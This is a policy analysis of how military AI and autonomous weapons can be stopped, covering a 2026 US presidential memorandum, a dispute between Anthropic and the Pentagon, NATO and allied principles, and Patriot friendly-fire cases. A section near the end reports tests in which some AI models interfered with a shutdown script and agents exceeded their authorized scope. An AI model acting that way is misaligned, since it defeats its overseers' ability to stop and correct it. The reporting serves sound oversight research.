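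It is unclear how often the review has taken place. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

### New orders in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how forces choose and strike targets. Bloomberg saw the text and reported that it describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. Withholding approval would then no longer be enough to prevent a mistake, because a monitor would have to notice it and intervene in time. The text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how long monitors would have to intervene or what means they would have to stop an action.

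On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and calls for a yearly review of the directive.

The memorandum requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This definition is broader than the directive because it covers planning software and chatbots as well as weapons. But it doesn't specify who monitors or who acts, which could be an operator, a supervisory process, or an engineer who repairs the model a month later. It also doesn't mention stopping a system. Switching a system off is presumably a corrective action, and sometimes the only adequate one, but an agency could argue that a plan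 for regular software updates was enough.

Another definition in NSPM-11 may discourage automatic stops. Agencies' systems must also be robust, which the memorandum defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The Defense Innovation Board had recommended that a system halt or consult a person when it leaves its intended domain. A drone that lands when its camera ices over follows that advice, but a contractor could plausibly rate it insufficiently robust. The two aims are compatible if the tests give credit for a safe halt. The memorandum gave the agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods, which are the natural place to settle this.

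### The missing directive

The deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December. It could have issued one without releasing it, although it made both earlier versions public. If it has not issued one, the 2023 directive still applies and could remain valid until January 2033, since Human Rights Watch notes that such directives last up to ten years.

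Lawyers at Crowell & Moring (2026), a firm that advises government contractors, warned in June that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. The senior reviews seem the most likely target, because they take time and the memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The clauses on stopping weapons do not themselves delay approval much. A new directive could keep all of these clauses but still weaken them if fewer people checked whether weapons complied.

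The Pentagon is reorganising around the weapons that the directive governs. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners want a nominee for commander by 7 January and the command operating by 1 October 2027. She lists no deadline for the new directive.

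The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028, which begins the same day. Engineers will have to decide well before then how those weapons stop, so a late directive may come after those decisions.

### What Congress has asked

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. In the letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he credits the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination" and worries that a hurried update would weaken its safeguards. He asked for answers by 26 June to six questions about friendly fire, harm to civilians in host nations, briefings for allies, and the staff assigned to reducing civilian harm, but did not ask who or what should stop a weapon.

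Gallego's questions do make a missed stop look more serious. He points out that an accident could lead an ally to restrict American bases or overflights, which gives an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon fielded too quickly. The adversary would try to make the weapon's checks miss the error so that it keeps going, whereas most discussions of hostile triggering concern an enemy who makes a weapon stop. Any measure that makes a stop harder to trigger, such as a higher alarm threshold, makes this kind of attack easier.

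Gallego also asked about targeting recommendations from AI decision-support software, which the 2023 directive does not cover, so a full answer would have to come from another policy.

Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 would change how the military organises its work on autonomous systems, but would not set a rule for them. According to the National Law Review, it would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. In October the provision was only in the Senate's version, and it was uncertain whether the final bill would include it.

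Testing authority could affect stops indirectly, because a command whose job is to field drones quickly would also help judge whether they stop properly. The 2023 directive limits this conflict of interest by having the Pentagon's separate director of operational testing set standards, but this would help only if the new directive keeps that arrangement. ARI's proposal for a five-second human decision window deals with stops more directly.

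### The supplier's switch

In addition to the operator and the military's own software, the company that sells an AI model may now be able to stop its use. The company may be able to cut off a customer's access or run filters that block certain requests, and it can train the model to refuse them. Cutting off access is a human stop if an employee decides to do it and an automatic one if misuse-detection software suspends the account. A filter is a supervisory process under the supplier's control. A refusal is an automatic stop inside the model.

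NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system that American personnel depend on. This wording is ambiguous. If the words about approval apply to the whole list, a supplier may keep a cut-off that the government knows about and has approved. If they apply only to modifying a system, no supplier may keep a cut-off, even one the Pentagon wants. The first reading is more plausible because the government has little reason to forbid itself a safeguard, but a cautious contractor might remove the cut-off anyway.

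The requirement concerns what a supplier is able to do, so a promise not to use a cut-off may not be enough. Running the model on government computers that the supplier cannot reach would remove the supplier's ability to cut it off. The supplier would also be unable to see how the model is behaving, so the government would have to watch for faults that the supplier's engineers might have recognised sooner.

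Refusals are harder to classify. A company that trains a model to decline certain requests has no power over the model after handing it over, but the refusals still prevent some uses. The government could approve the refusals when it buys the model, or have the model retrained to remove them. The memorandum also requires AI to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, which favours retraining.

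A supplier and a commander can disagree about a refusal even if they agree on the facts. For example, if 10% of the requests a filter blocks are real misuse, a supplier who considers allowing misuse 30 times as bad as refusing a legitimate request should keep the filter, because that supplier should block any request with more than a 1/31 (3.2%) chance of being misuse. A commander in the middle of an operation may consider the two errors equally bad, and should then block only requests that are more likely than not to be misuse. That commander should reject the filter, because nine out of ten requests it blocks are legitimate. Improving the filter would settle the disagreement only if more than half of the requests it blocked were real misuse.

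Buying models from several companies reduces the harm from a wrongful cut-off, because another model can take over. The memorandum orders agencies to do this and blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". A spare model would not help much if every supplier trained its models to refuse the same requests, or if a unit had built its software around a single model.

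The case for removing a supplier's remote cut-off is strongest where an enemy could use it. Hackers who broke into the supplier could use the cut-off to disable military systems that they could not reach directly. An enemy who knew which subjects made a model refuse could also trigger refusals by putting those subjects into documents that American analysts were likely to give the model.

Removing the switch also has a disadvantage, because the supplier is often the first to discover a defect that affects many customers. Under the memorandum, the supplier would need the government's approval before changing a faulty model, and probably before withdrawing one. An hour's delay may do no harm with planning software, and the supplier could use the time to explain the problem, but delay matters more for weapons. The 2023 directive requires the Pentagon to show, before fielding, that a weapon "can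 be reprogrammed with sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour. If only the supplier can retrain the model, waiting for approval makes the correction take longer.

The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

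### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, which sold its Claude models to the Pentagon but ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without people. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and its officials objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. The Pentagon rejected the limits on 27 February 2026 and then labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company sued.

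The government and Anthropic also disagreed about whether the company could disable Claude during military operations. In court filings in March, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might do so, or alter the model, if it believed that the Pentagon had crossed the company's limits. An Anthropic executive replied in a sworn statement that the company could not do this once the military had the model running. If the executive is right, Anthropic's limits depended on its contract and on Claude's training, and a ban on remote cut-offs would have changed little.

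The Pentagon has the better argument about remote cut-offs. A commander has to know that a system will be available, and voters cannot hold a company to account for a military decision. But this does not justify going without the safeguard that Anthropic wanted for autonomous weapons. Amodei's worry about unreliable models applies whether the supplier or the government has the authority to act on it, and the Pentagon could reject a supplier's limits while imposing similar ones itself. NSPM-11 takes the cut-off switch away from the supplier but does not expressly require the government to have its own. Its closest requirement is that AI be controllable, which is defined loosely enough that an agency could comply without a switch.

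### When a model does not stop

A government switch is useful only if it works when the model does not cooperate. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut their computer down partway through. Some models interfered with the script to keep working. A few did so even when the researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown.

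It is not obvious what this behaviour shows. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that it disappeared in their tests when the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. They attributed it to confusion about which instruction mattered more, not to a wish to survive. That is reassuring about the models' motives, but military systems will often receive conflicting instructions. For example, a system might be ordered to complete a mission at all costs and then ordered to stop by someone who may not have time to explain which order takes priority.

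Models can also exceed their authorized scope when nobody has ordered them to stop, as some agents did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. The institute's staff could end those runs from outside, without the agents' cooperation.

The same approach would suit the Pentagon. Unlike a typed instruction to stop, cutting off a model's computing power, network access or permissions does not depend on the model's interpretation. The supplier's engineers may be best placed to build such a shutoff, and NSPM-11 allows them to do so if the government controls it afterwards.

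## What NATO and allied texts say about who may stop a system

America's allies have written their own rules for military AI. Most of these call for a way to stop a misbehaving system, or for human control over it, but like the Pentagon's 2020 principle, they do not specify whether a person or a machine stops the system.

The oldest text is a set of six principles that NATO adopted in 2021. The fifth, governability, covers stopping a system. In February 2023 the United States proposed a non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it later revised. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Britain has a policy statement, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022),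 and internal rules that put it into effect, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. Japan's main text is its Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025). The newest text, *Pathways to Action*, comes from REAIM (2026), a series of international summits on responsible military AI that held its third meeting in A Coruña, Spain.

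| Text | Operative phrase | Subject of the verb | Automatic stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2021 | "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" | System, which must "allow for" the steps | Unmentioned |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 draft | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | State, which must give systems the ability | Required on a literal reading |
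| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Disengaging or deactivating, as examples of a response | State | Unmentioned |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters" | Nobody | Allowed |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936, 2024 | "must be halted in a safe manner" | Nobody | Allowed |
| Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025 | "appropriate human involvement" | Nobody | Not ruled out |
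| REAIM, 2026 | "the nature and degree of human involvement should be appropriate" | Nobody | Unmentioned |

An operator is not the subject of any of these phrases.

### NATO and the Political Declaration

NATO's clause requires AI applications to "allow for" the ability to stop a system. The application need not perform the stop itself, so either an operator's switch or a supervisory process would meet the requirement. The clause therefore avoids the ambiguity in the Pentagon's wording over whether the department or the AI must be able to stop a system.

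The words "such as" weaken the clause by making disengagement and deactivation examples of what an ally might do. If a logistics program starts sending one base far too much fuel, the best step may be to cap its orders while it keeps running. But an ally could also field a weapon with no off switch and argue that it can take other steps, such as correcting the software after the mission. That argument would fail under the Pentagon's text, which requires an ability to disengage or deactivate.

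NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 kept the same six principles. NATO's plan for autonomous systems extends them to any that use AI, but does not address who may stop one. In October 2022 NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help allies put the principles into practice (NATO 2022), and JSP 936 reports that by November 2024 the board was developing a certification standard. Certifiers will need more than the governability principle gives them, because whether an application allows for "steps" is close to a yes-or-no question, whereas they can measure how long a stop takes or how often it happens needlessly.

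The American draft of the Political Declaration stayed closer to the Pentagon's text. In the wording quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states should design AI capabilities "so that they possess" the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems. Read literally, this requires the AI to do the stopping, a problem the Defense Innovation Board's draft shared. The final version avoids it by saying that states should put safeguards in place, and it treats stopping a system as one possible response to unintended behaviour, much as NATO does.

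The February draft also asked states to monitor systems that keep learning after deployment, to make sure "critical safety features have not been degraded". An off switch is presumably one of those features. The clause partly addresses Danny Hillis's worry about systems that get around their designers' rules.

### Britain's two texts

Britain's two texts are the most detailed, and neither requires that a person be able to stop every system. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but this can be either real-time supervision or limits set in advance. A commander who sets an area, a time limit and a list of permitted targets before launch has therefore exercised control, and an automatic stop at those limits carries out the commander's decision.

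The ministry doesn't always want real-time supervision, and gives the example of a ship attacked by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. A person could not approve every shot in that case, but a supervisor with a veto could still stop the firing after a first mistaken shot. The main risk of a veto is that the supervisor may use it wrongly, which could sink the ship. The ministry may therefore be right about this case, but its argument is weaker for slower threats.

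The policy is stricter about accepting a system into service. The duty holder, the official who takes responsibility for its risks, should refuse unless satisfied that they can "exercise control commensurate with the various risks". This passage does not mention a switch to stop the system, but a duty holder asked to accept an interceptor that nobody could recall would have good reason to ask about one.

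JSP 936 contains the clearest order to stop a system. If an AI system presents unacceptable ethical risks, for instance because it is already causing severe harm, its deployment or development "must be halted in a safe manner". An operational system that strays outside acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". JSP 936 uses "must" only for compulsory requirements, but both sentences are in the passive voice and do not identify who must act.

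The mention of a review suggests that the ministry had in mind withdrawing a system from service, which might take hours or days, rather than breaking off an attack. But the rule does cover how a system returns to service, which NATO's principles and the Pentagon's leave out. Software may be able to take a system out of use, but returning it requires a review, presumably by people.

Other clauses come closer to requiring an automatic stop. Measures must be in place to limit a system's behaviour, and the limits may be on area, time or function. Developers must also demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs outside the conditions for which they designed it. The AI must then respond safely by itself, at least until somebody intervenes, although the safe response might be to continue cautiously. Where an enemy may cause the problem, JSP 936 calls for careful thought about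 whether the system should "fail safe" (stop) or "fail operational" (keep working in some form). The American memorandum NSPM-11 leans towards "fail operational".

JSP 936 also requires monitoring of the AI's performance and surroundings at an appropriate rate, but gives no figure. If software checks performance once an hour, a fault can go unnoticed for almost an hour before anyone starts deciding what to do.

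One paragraph could help the ministry choose between human and automatic stops, though it wasn't written for that purpose. Under it, those responsible for assurance may argue that the risk is no greater than before when AI replaces a human decision-maker. An AI monitor that replaced an operator might pass this test by missing fewer real faults. If it also made more false stops, the ministry would need to put values on F and M, the losses from a false stop and a missed one, to tell whether the overall risk had fallen.

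The rules are also less strict in practice than the word "must" implies. A cover note calls them an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot comply may adapt them after assessing the extra risk. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes a handbook that the ministry's Defence AI Centre published in 2026 to help teams and suppliers apply JSP 936. The handbook recommends "system cards" that record the risks and environment of each deployed system, and these could easily include who or what can stop it. When Whittaker wrote, the ministry was still developing the handbook's section on law, ethics and governance.

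### Japan, Canada, Australia and REAIM

Japan comes closest to requiring human involvement. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'* reports that the defence ministry will not permit research or development of weapons in which AI selects and engages targets without human intervention. Each project goes through a three-stage review covering risk, law and technology. The ministry's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) lists projects already in development, including AI for uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed combat-support vessel whose development runs until 2030. Applying the rules to research is sensible because adding a stop to a design is much cheaper than adding one to a finished vessel.

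What counts as intervention is less clear. If a person has to approve each target, the ban in effect guarantees that a human can stop an attack until the weapon fires. If a veto is enough, the ban allows supervised weapons, perhaps even those whose operators have too little time to use the veto. On either reading, developers may add an automatic stop, because the ban restricts a weapon's ability to attack by itself, not its ability to break off an attack.

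The difference between approval and veto will matter more as operations speed up. In September 2026 a Japanese defence official warned that cooperation with the United States would be difficult if Japan's forces could not keep up, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry wants to use AI as much as possible while keeping people involved, which is easier if people can veto an action than if they must approve it.

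As a NATO member, Canada has the alliance's wording as its baseline. It has also chaired work on the Political Declaration, which 54 states had endorsed by March 2024 (Akin, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024).

Australia is outside NATO, and its partners word their standards differently. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" with a British one of "appropriate human oversight". It offers draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. The article also shows how easily these standards can be weakened in paraphrase. The central phrase of Britain's JSP 936 is "meaningful human control", which sounds much stronger than oversight, since someone can oversee a system without being able to stop it.

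Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan endorsed the REAIM document, which lists loss of control among the risks of military AI but has no clause on stopping a system. The most relevant passage holds states and individuals accountable for their decisions, "including both actions and omissions". A commander who could have stopped a system and chose not to is therefore as accountable as one who launched it. The document also calls on states to consider training and fatigue when they decide how far to involve people, which is a reason not to rely on a tired operator as the only way to stop a system.

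The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing states. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, had earlier counted 40 and noted that more than 60 endorsed the previous summit's document. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration, so it does not give the United States and its allies a common rule.

### Why the drafters left the choice open

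Governments have published some of their reasons. The British policy says its application "cannot be uniform or technology-specific" because uses of AI vary widely. NATO's principles also cover every type of AI application, and a payroll program does not need the same kind of stop as an interceptor. The British ministry also argued that limits set early would risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated".

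The sources also document disagreement between states, though not specifically over who may stop a system. Britain expected it to be "challenging to reach international agreement on definitions" of autonomy. NATO acknowledged that some allies already had their own principles and called its text a baseline. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first, and a Reuters report carried by Dawn describes some countries as uncomfortable even though the document was non-binding. Fewer would probably have signed if it had required a human override, but that is an inference.

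General Shanahan attributed most of the Pentagon's changes to lawyers, but outside the United States legal caution is also an inference, and no comparable account explains NATO's wording. A simpler explanation is that NATO copied from the Pentagon's text of the year before. NATO based its principles on "Allied approaches", and both texts' governability clauses use "unintended consequences" and "unintended behaviour" and pair disengagement with deactivation. If the drafters started from the Pentagon's text, the words "human or automated" had already been removed, and the allies may never have debated them.

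Secrecy might explain why no text gives thresholds, since an enemy who knew what triggers a stop could try to cause one. It is a weaker explanation for the missing words, because an enemy would learn very little from knowing that a system has an operator's switch.

The texts are vaguer than the documented reasons for their vagueness justify. Systems differ, so no single kind of stop can suit them all, but a rule could require each state to record, for every system, whether a person, the system itself or a supervisory process can stop it. Such a rule would still apply as technology changes and would not force any ally to accept another's preference. It would also be useful to allies who fight together.

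### Two interceptors under one principle

Suppose two NATO members defend the same airfield. Country A's interceptor breaks off by itself if its software classifies the target as friendly, but nobody can recall it after launch. Country B's interceptor has no such software, but its operator can order it to destroy itself. If the missiles fly at the same speed as in the earlier air-defence example and the operator again needs 13 seconds, B's stop works only if the aircraft is more than 9.1 km away. Both interceptors satisfy NATO's principle.

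If both batteries mistakenly fire at a friendly aircraft 5 km away, A's software can break off the engagement in time, provided it recognises the error, but B's operator is too slow. Because both countries have promised "the ability to take steps", A's commander might wrongly assume that pilots are as safe near B's battery as near A's.

At 15 km the positions can be reversed. Suppose A's software mistakes the aircraft for an enemy and does not break off the attack. The pilot radios both batteries. B's operator destroys B's missile in time, but A's operator cannot stop A's. B's commander cannot assume that asking A to cease fire will stop a missile already in flight.

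A's automatic stop also affects B during a real attack. Suppose ten enemy drones approach, A and B each take five and fire one interceptor at each, and an interceptor that completes its flight succeeds nine times in ten. On average, one drone gets through. If the enemy imitates the signal of a friendly aircraft and this makes two of A's interceptors break off, A destroys 2.7 drones on average instead of 4.5, and 2.8 get through. B's crew, who have never seen an interceptor break off by itself, may think that A has destroyed those two drones. If A's system reports each break-off at once, and B has spare interceptors and time to fire them, B can expect to destroy 1.8 of the two, which brings the average number getting through back to one.

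Jamming would instead harm B, because an enemy who cuts the link between operator and missile removes B's only way to stop the missile, while A's still works. A cannot tell from the shared principle whether B's missile would then fly on or destroy itself.

The commanders could divide targets by range. A's interceptors would take those within about 9 km, where only an automatic stop is quick enough, and B's would take those farther out, where an operator has time to use information that the software lacks. But the inner zone would then depend on a stop that the enemy may have learned to trigger. To judge the trade-off, each commander needs to know how long the other's stop takes, what triggers it, how often it happens needlessly and what the missile does afterwards. The principle does not require either country to share this information.

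A's officials also set the threshold, deciding how high the estimated probability that a target is friendly must be before the software breaks off. They weighed the damage from an enemy who gets through against the loss of a friendly aircraft. Some of the friendly aircraft belong to B, which had no say in the decision.

JSP 936 would help in some circumstances if one of the countries were Britain. Before British forces use an ally's AI or related data, a senior officer responsible for AI must be satisfied that it meets British policy. This check would apply if the British battery fired at targets that its neighbour's AI had identified, but not if the two batteries merely stood side by side. JSP 936 does separately require developers to consider failures that spread between connected systems. When Britain shares its own AI with an ally, JSP 936 only recommends an equivalent check on how the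 ally will use it.

NATO's certification standard could require every ally to supply the same kinds of facts. This would suit the alliance's plan for autonomous systems, which calls for allies to deploy them together and "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". A certificate confirming only that an interceptor is governable would not help either commander, because both interceptors would qualify.

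## Air defence: operators with seconds to veto a machine

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where two operators watch a screen showing the objects the radar is following, called tracks. In one mode, Patriot fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. This severely tests a person's ability to stop the weapon, because the operator may have only seconds to object. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Later inquiries help explain why people who could have stopped the weapon did not.

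### Approval and veto

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of Patriot crews after the shootdowns. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes the computer has already classified the track, and an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

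*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation to air defence. At step 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step 6 it gives the operator "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Patriot's two modes roughly match these steps, so if the operator does nothing, the system holds fire in one mode and fires in the other.

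If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to check each track, the operator can check only six. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire at the other 14. In automatic mode, it fires at all 14 unchecked, including any that are really friendly aircraft.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are easier to confuse. Hawley calls its engagement software "brittle", meaning it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. He also objects that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence the computer's choices.

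When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to direct each step of the interception. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. According to Hawley, the Army then became complacent, relied more on the automatic mode, and cut the training and experience of its crews. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the human side of automation, but it had no effect.

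### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the symbol on the battery's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the Patriot crew. Such missiles home in on radar signals. Patriot queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a transponder that answers a coded signal, and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

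The symbol was wrong because the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. The programmers had based it on the many types available worldwide, so it also fitted a Tornado descending to land without an IFF reply. The board of inquiry thought the definition should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. The figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track appeared and when the computer classified it as a threat. A minute would let a crew ask somebody else or wait for another look, but in ten seconds it can do little more than decide whether to trust the symbol.

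The board concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the Patriot crew could probably have avoided shooting it down by waiting, without working out what it was. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, they could have lost their radar and their lives by waiting, and they had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

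The operators also had little other information to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

This may not have been a failure to veto. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode, but does not name the mode. Hawley's account suggests automatic mode, since he describes commanders afterwards looking for a way to "remain in automatic engagement mode" more safely. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, the crew had to approve the shot and did, so requiring approval instead of relying on a veto would not have saved the Tornado.

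### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. The restriction covered the whole battery and was meant to give people a second look at each target.

On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier from central Iraq. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing a summary by US Central Command, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also concluded that the jet was a missile heading for them. The matching reports made both batteries and the command centre more confident.

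The two batteries' reports should have added less confidence than they did, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and classification software, and the command centre relied on what they reported. Hawley writes that the ballistic missile on their screens was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference.

The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor, which uses its own seeker as it nears the target, found the jet. The strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

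According to Central Command's summary, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts may describe the same words, since Hawley himself calls the order to make ready "tantamount to an order to engage". If his version is right, the director lifted the stop without realising it. When the automatic mode is still running behind a standby setting, an order to make ready becomes an order to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have kept the two orders separate.

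The operators could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board thought they had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a jet.

### Why the crews trusted the screen

Hawley's 2007 study quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" and thought the system too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The Army's personnel practices also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. But Hawley traces the problem further back, to a series of operational tests that had shown Patriot could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully fix this and training did not cover it, so crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes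 and never tested whether they could.

Other researchers also look for causes outside the control van. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the 2003 shootdowns as one of four cases supporting its theory that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. ARI argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a system is fielded. This seems right about Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode, but less so about the launcher standby rule, which commanders invented during the war, or the Tornado crew's missing communications.

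People are also poorly suited to watching for rare errors. Hawley and colleagues cite research that even highly motivated operators struggle to watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre and asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Some operators instead had to deal with false warnings. A report in the AI Incident Database recounts that crews saw spurious tracks labelled as incoming ballistic missiles and wondered whether they were real. Seeing many false tracks makes crews doubt the display without helping them identify which warnings are false.

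The Defense Science Board (2005), another panel of advisers to the Pentagon, found a further reason, which was that coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. In 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties through the same airspace. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, even though it mistakenly shot down an aircraft in only about 1 in 20,000 sorties. This is the same effect as in the earlier example of the monitor, whose 1% error rate made most of its alarms false.

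The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, and training that taught operators to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for Iraq. The operators seem to have followed the protocol as intended. The Pentagon had for years required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the phrase and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In his view, an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

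### Aegis and adjustable automation

Crews of the Navy's Aegis system have finer control over what they automate. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how they write rules, called doctrine statements, that specify which kinds of track the system should respond to and how. A rule can depend on features such as speed, altitude and IFF response. The modes range from manual control to Auto-Special, in which Aegis fires on any track that fits an active rule unless somebody stops it. A fire-inhibit switch blocks all firing, whatever rules are active.

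A captain can let Aegis fire by itself at fast, low missiles coming from a hostile coast, while a person decides whether to fire at anything else. A Patriot crew in 2003 had less freedom to divide targets this way, although the batteries that shot at the F/A-18 had automatic mode set specifically for ballistic missiles.

Some experimental evidence supports adjustable automation. Hawley and colleagues report a 1996 study by Parasuraman and others in which people who could shift tasks between themselves and the machine as they worked outperformed those with a fixed division of labour. But more control also gives the crew more chances to make mistakes, since the machine will apply a badly written rule to every track that matches it.

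Aegis also does not protect against a crew that misreads its own display. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain authorised the shot. An automatic check that blocked firing on a climbing aircraft, or prominently displayed the contradiction, would have been more likely to prevent the shot than another human veto.

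### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and overlook evidence against it. Mary Cummings (2004), an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* that time pressure worsens this bias, because people stop looking for contradictory information once the computer has offered a solution. If so, a short veto window is a particularly weak safeguard, because operators need time to look for a reason to object and the engagement leaves them little.

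Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested the bias on a larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could use advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. People with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

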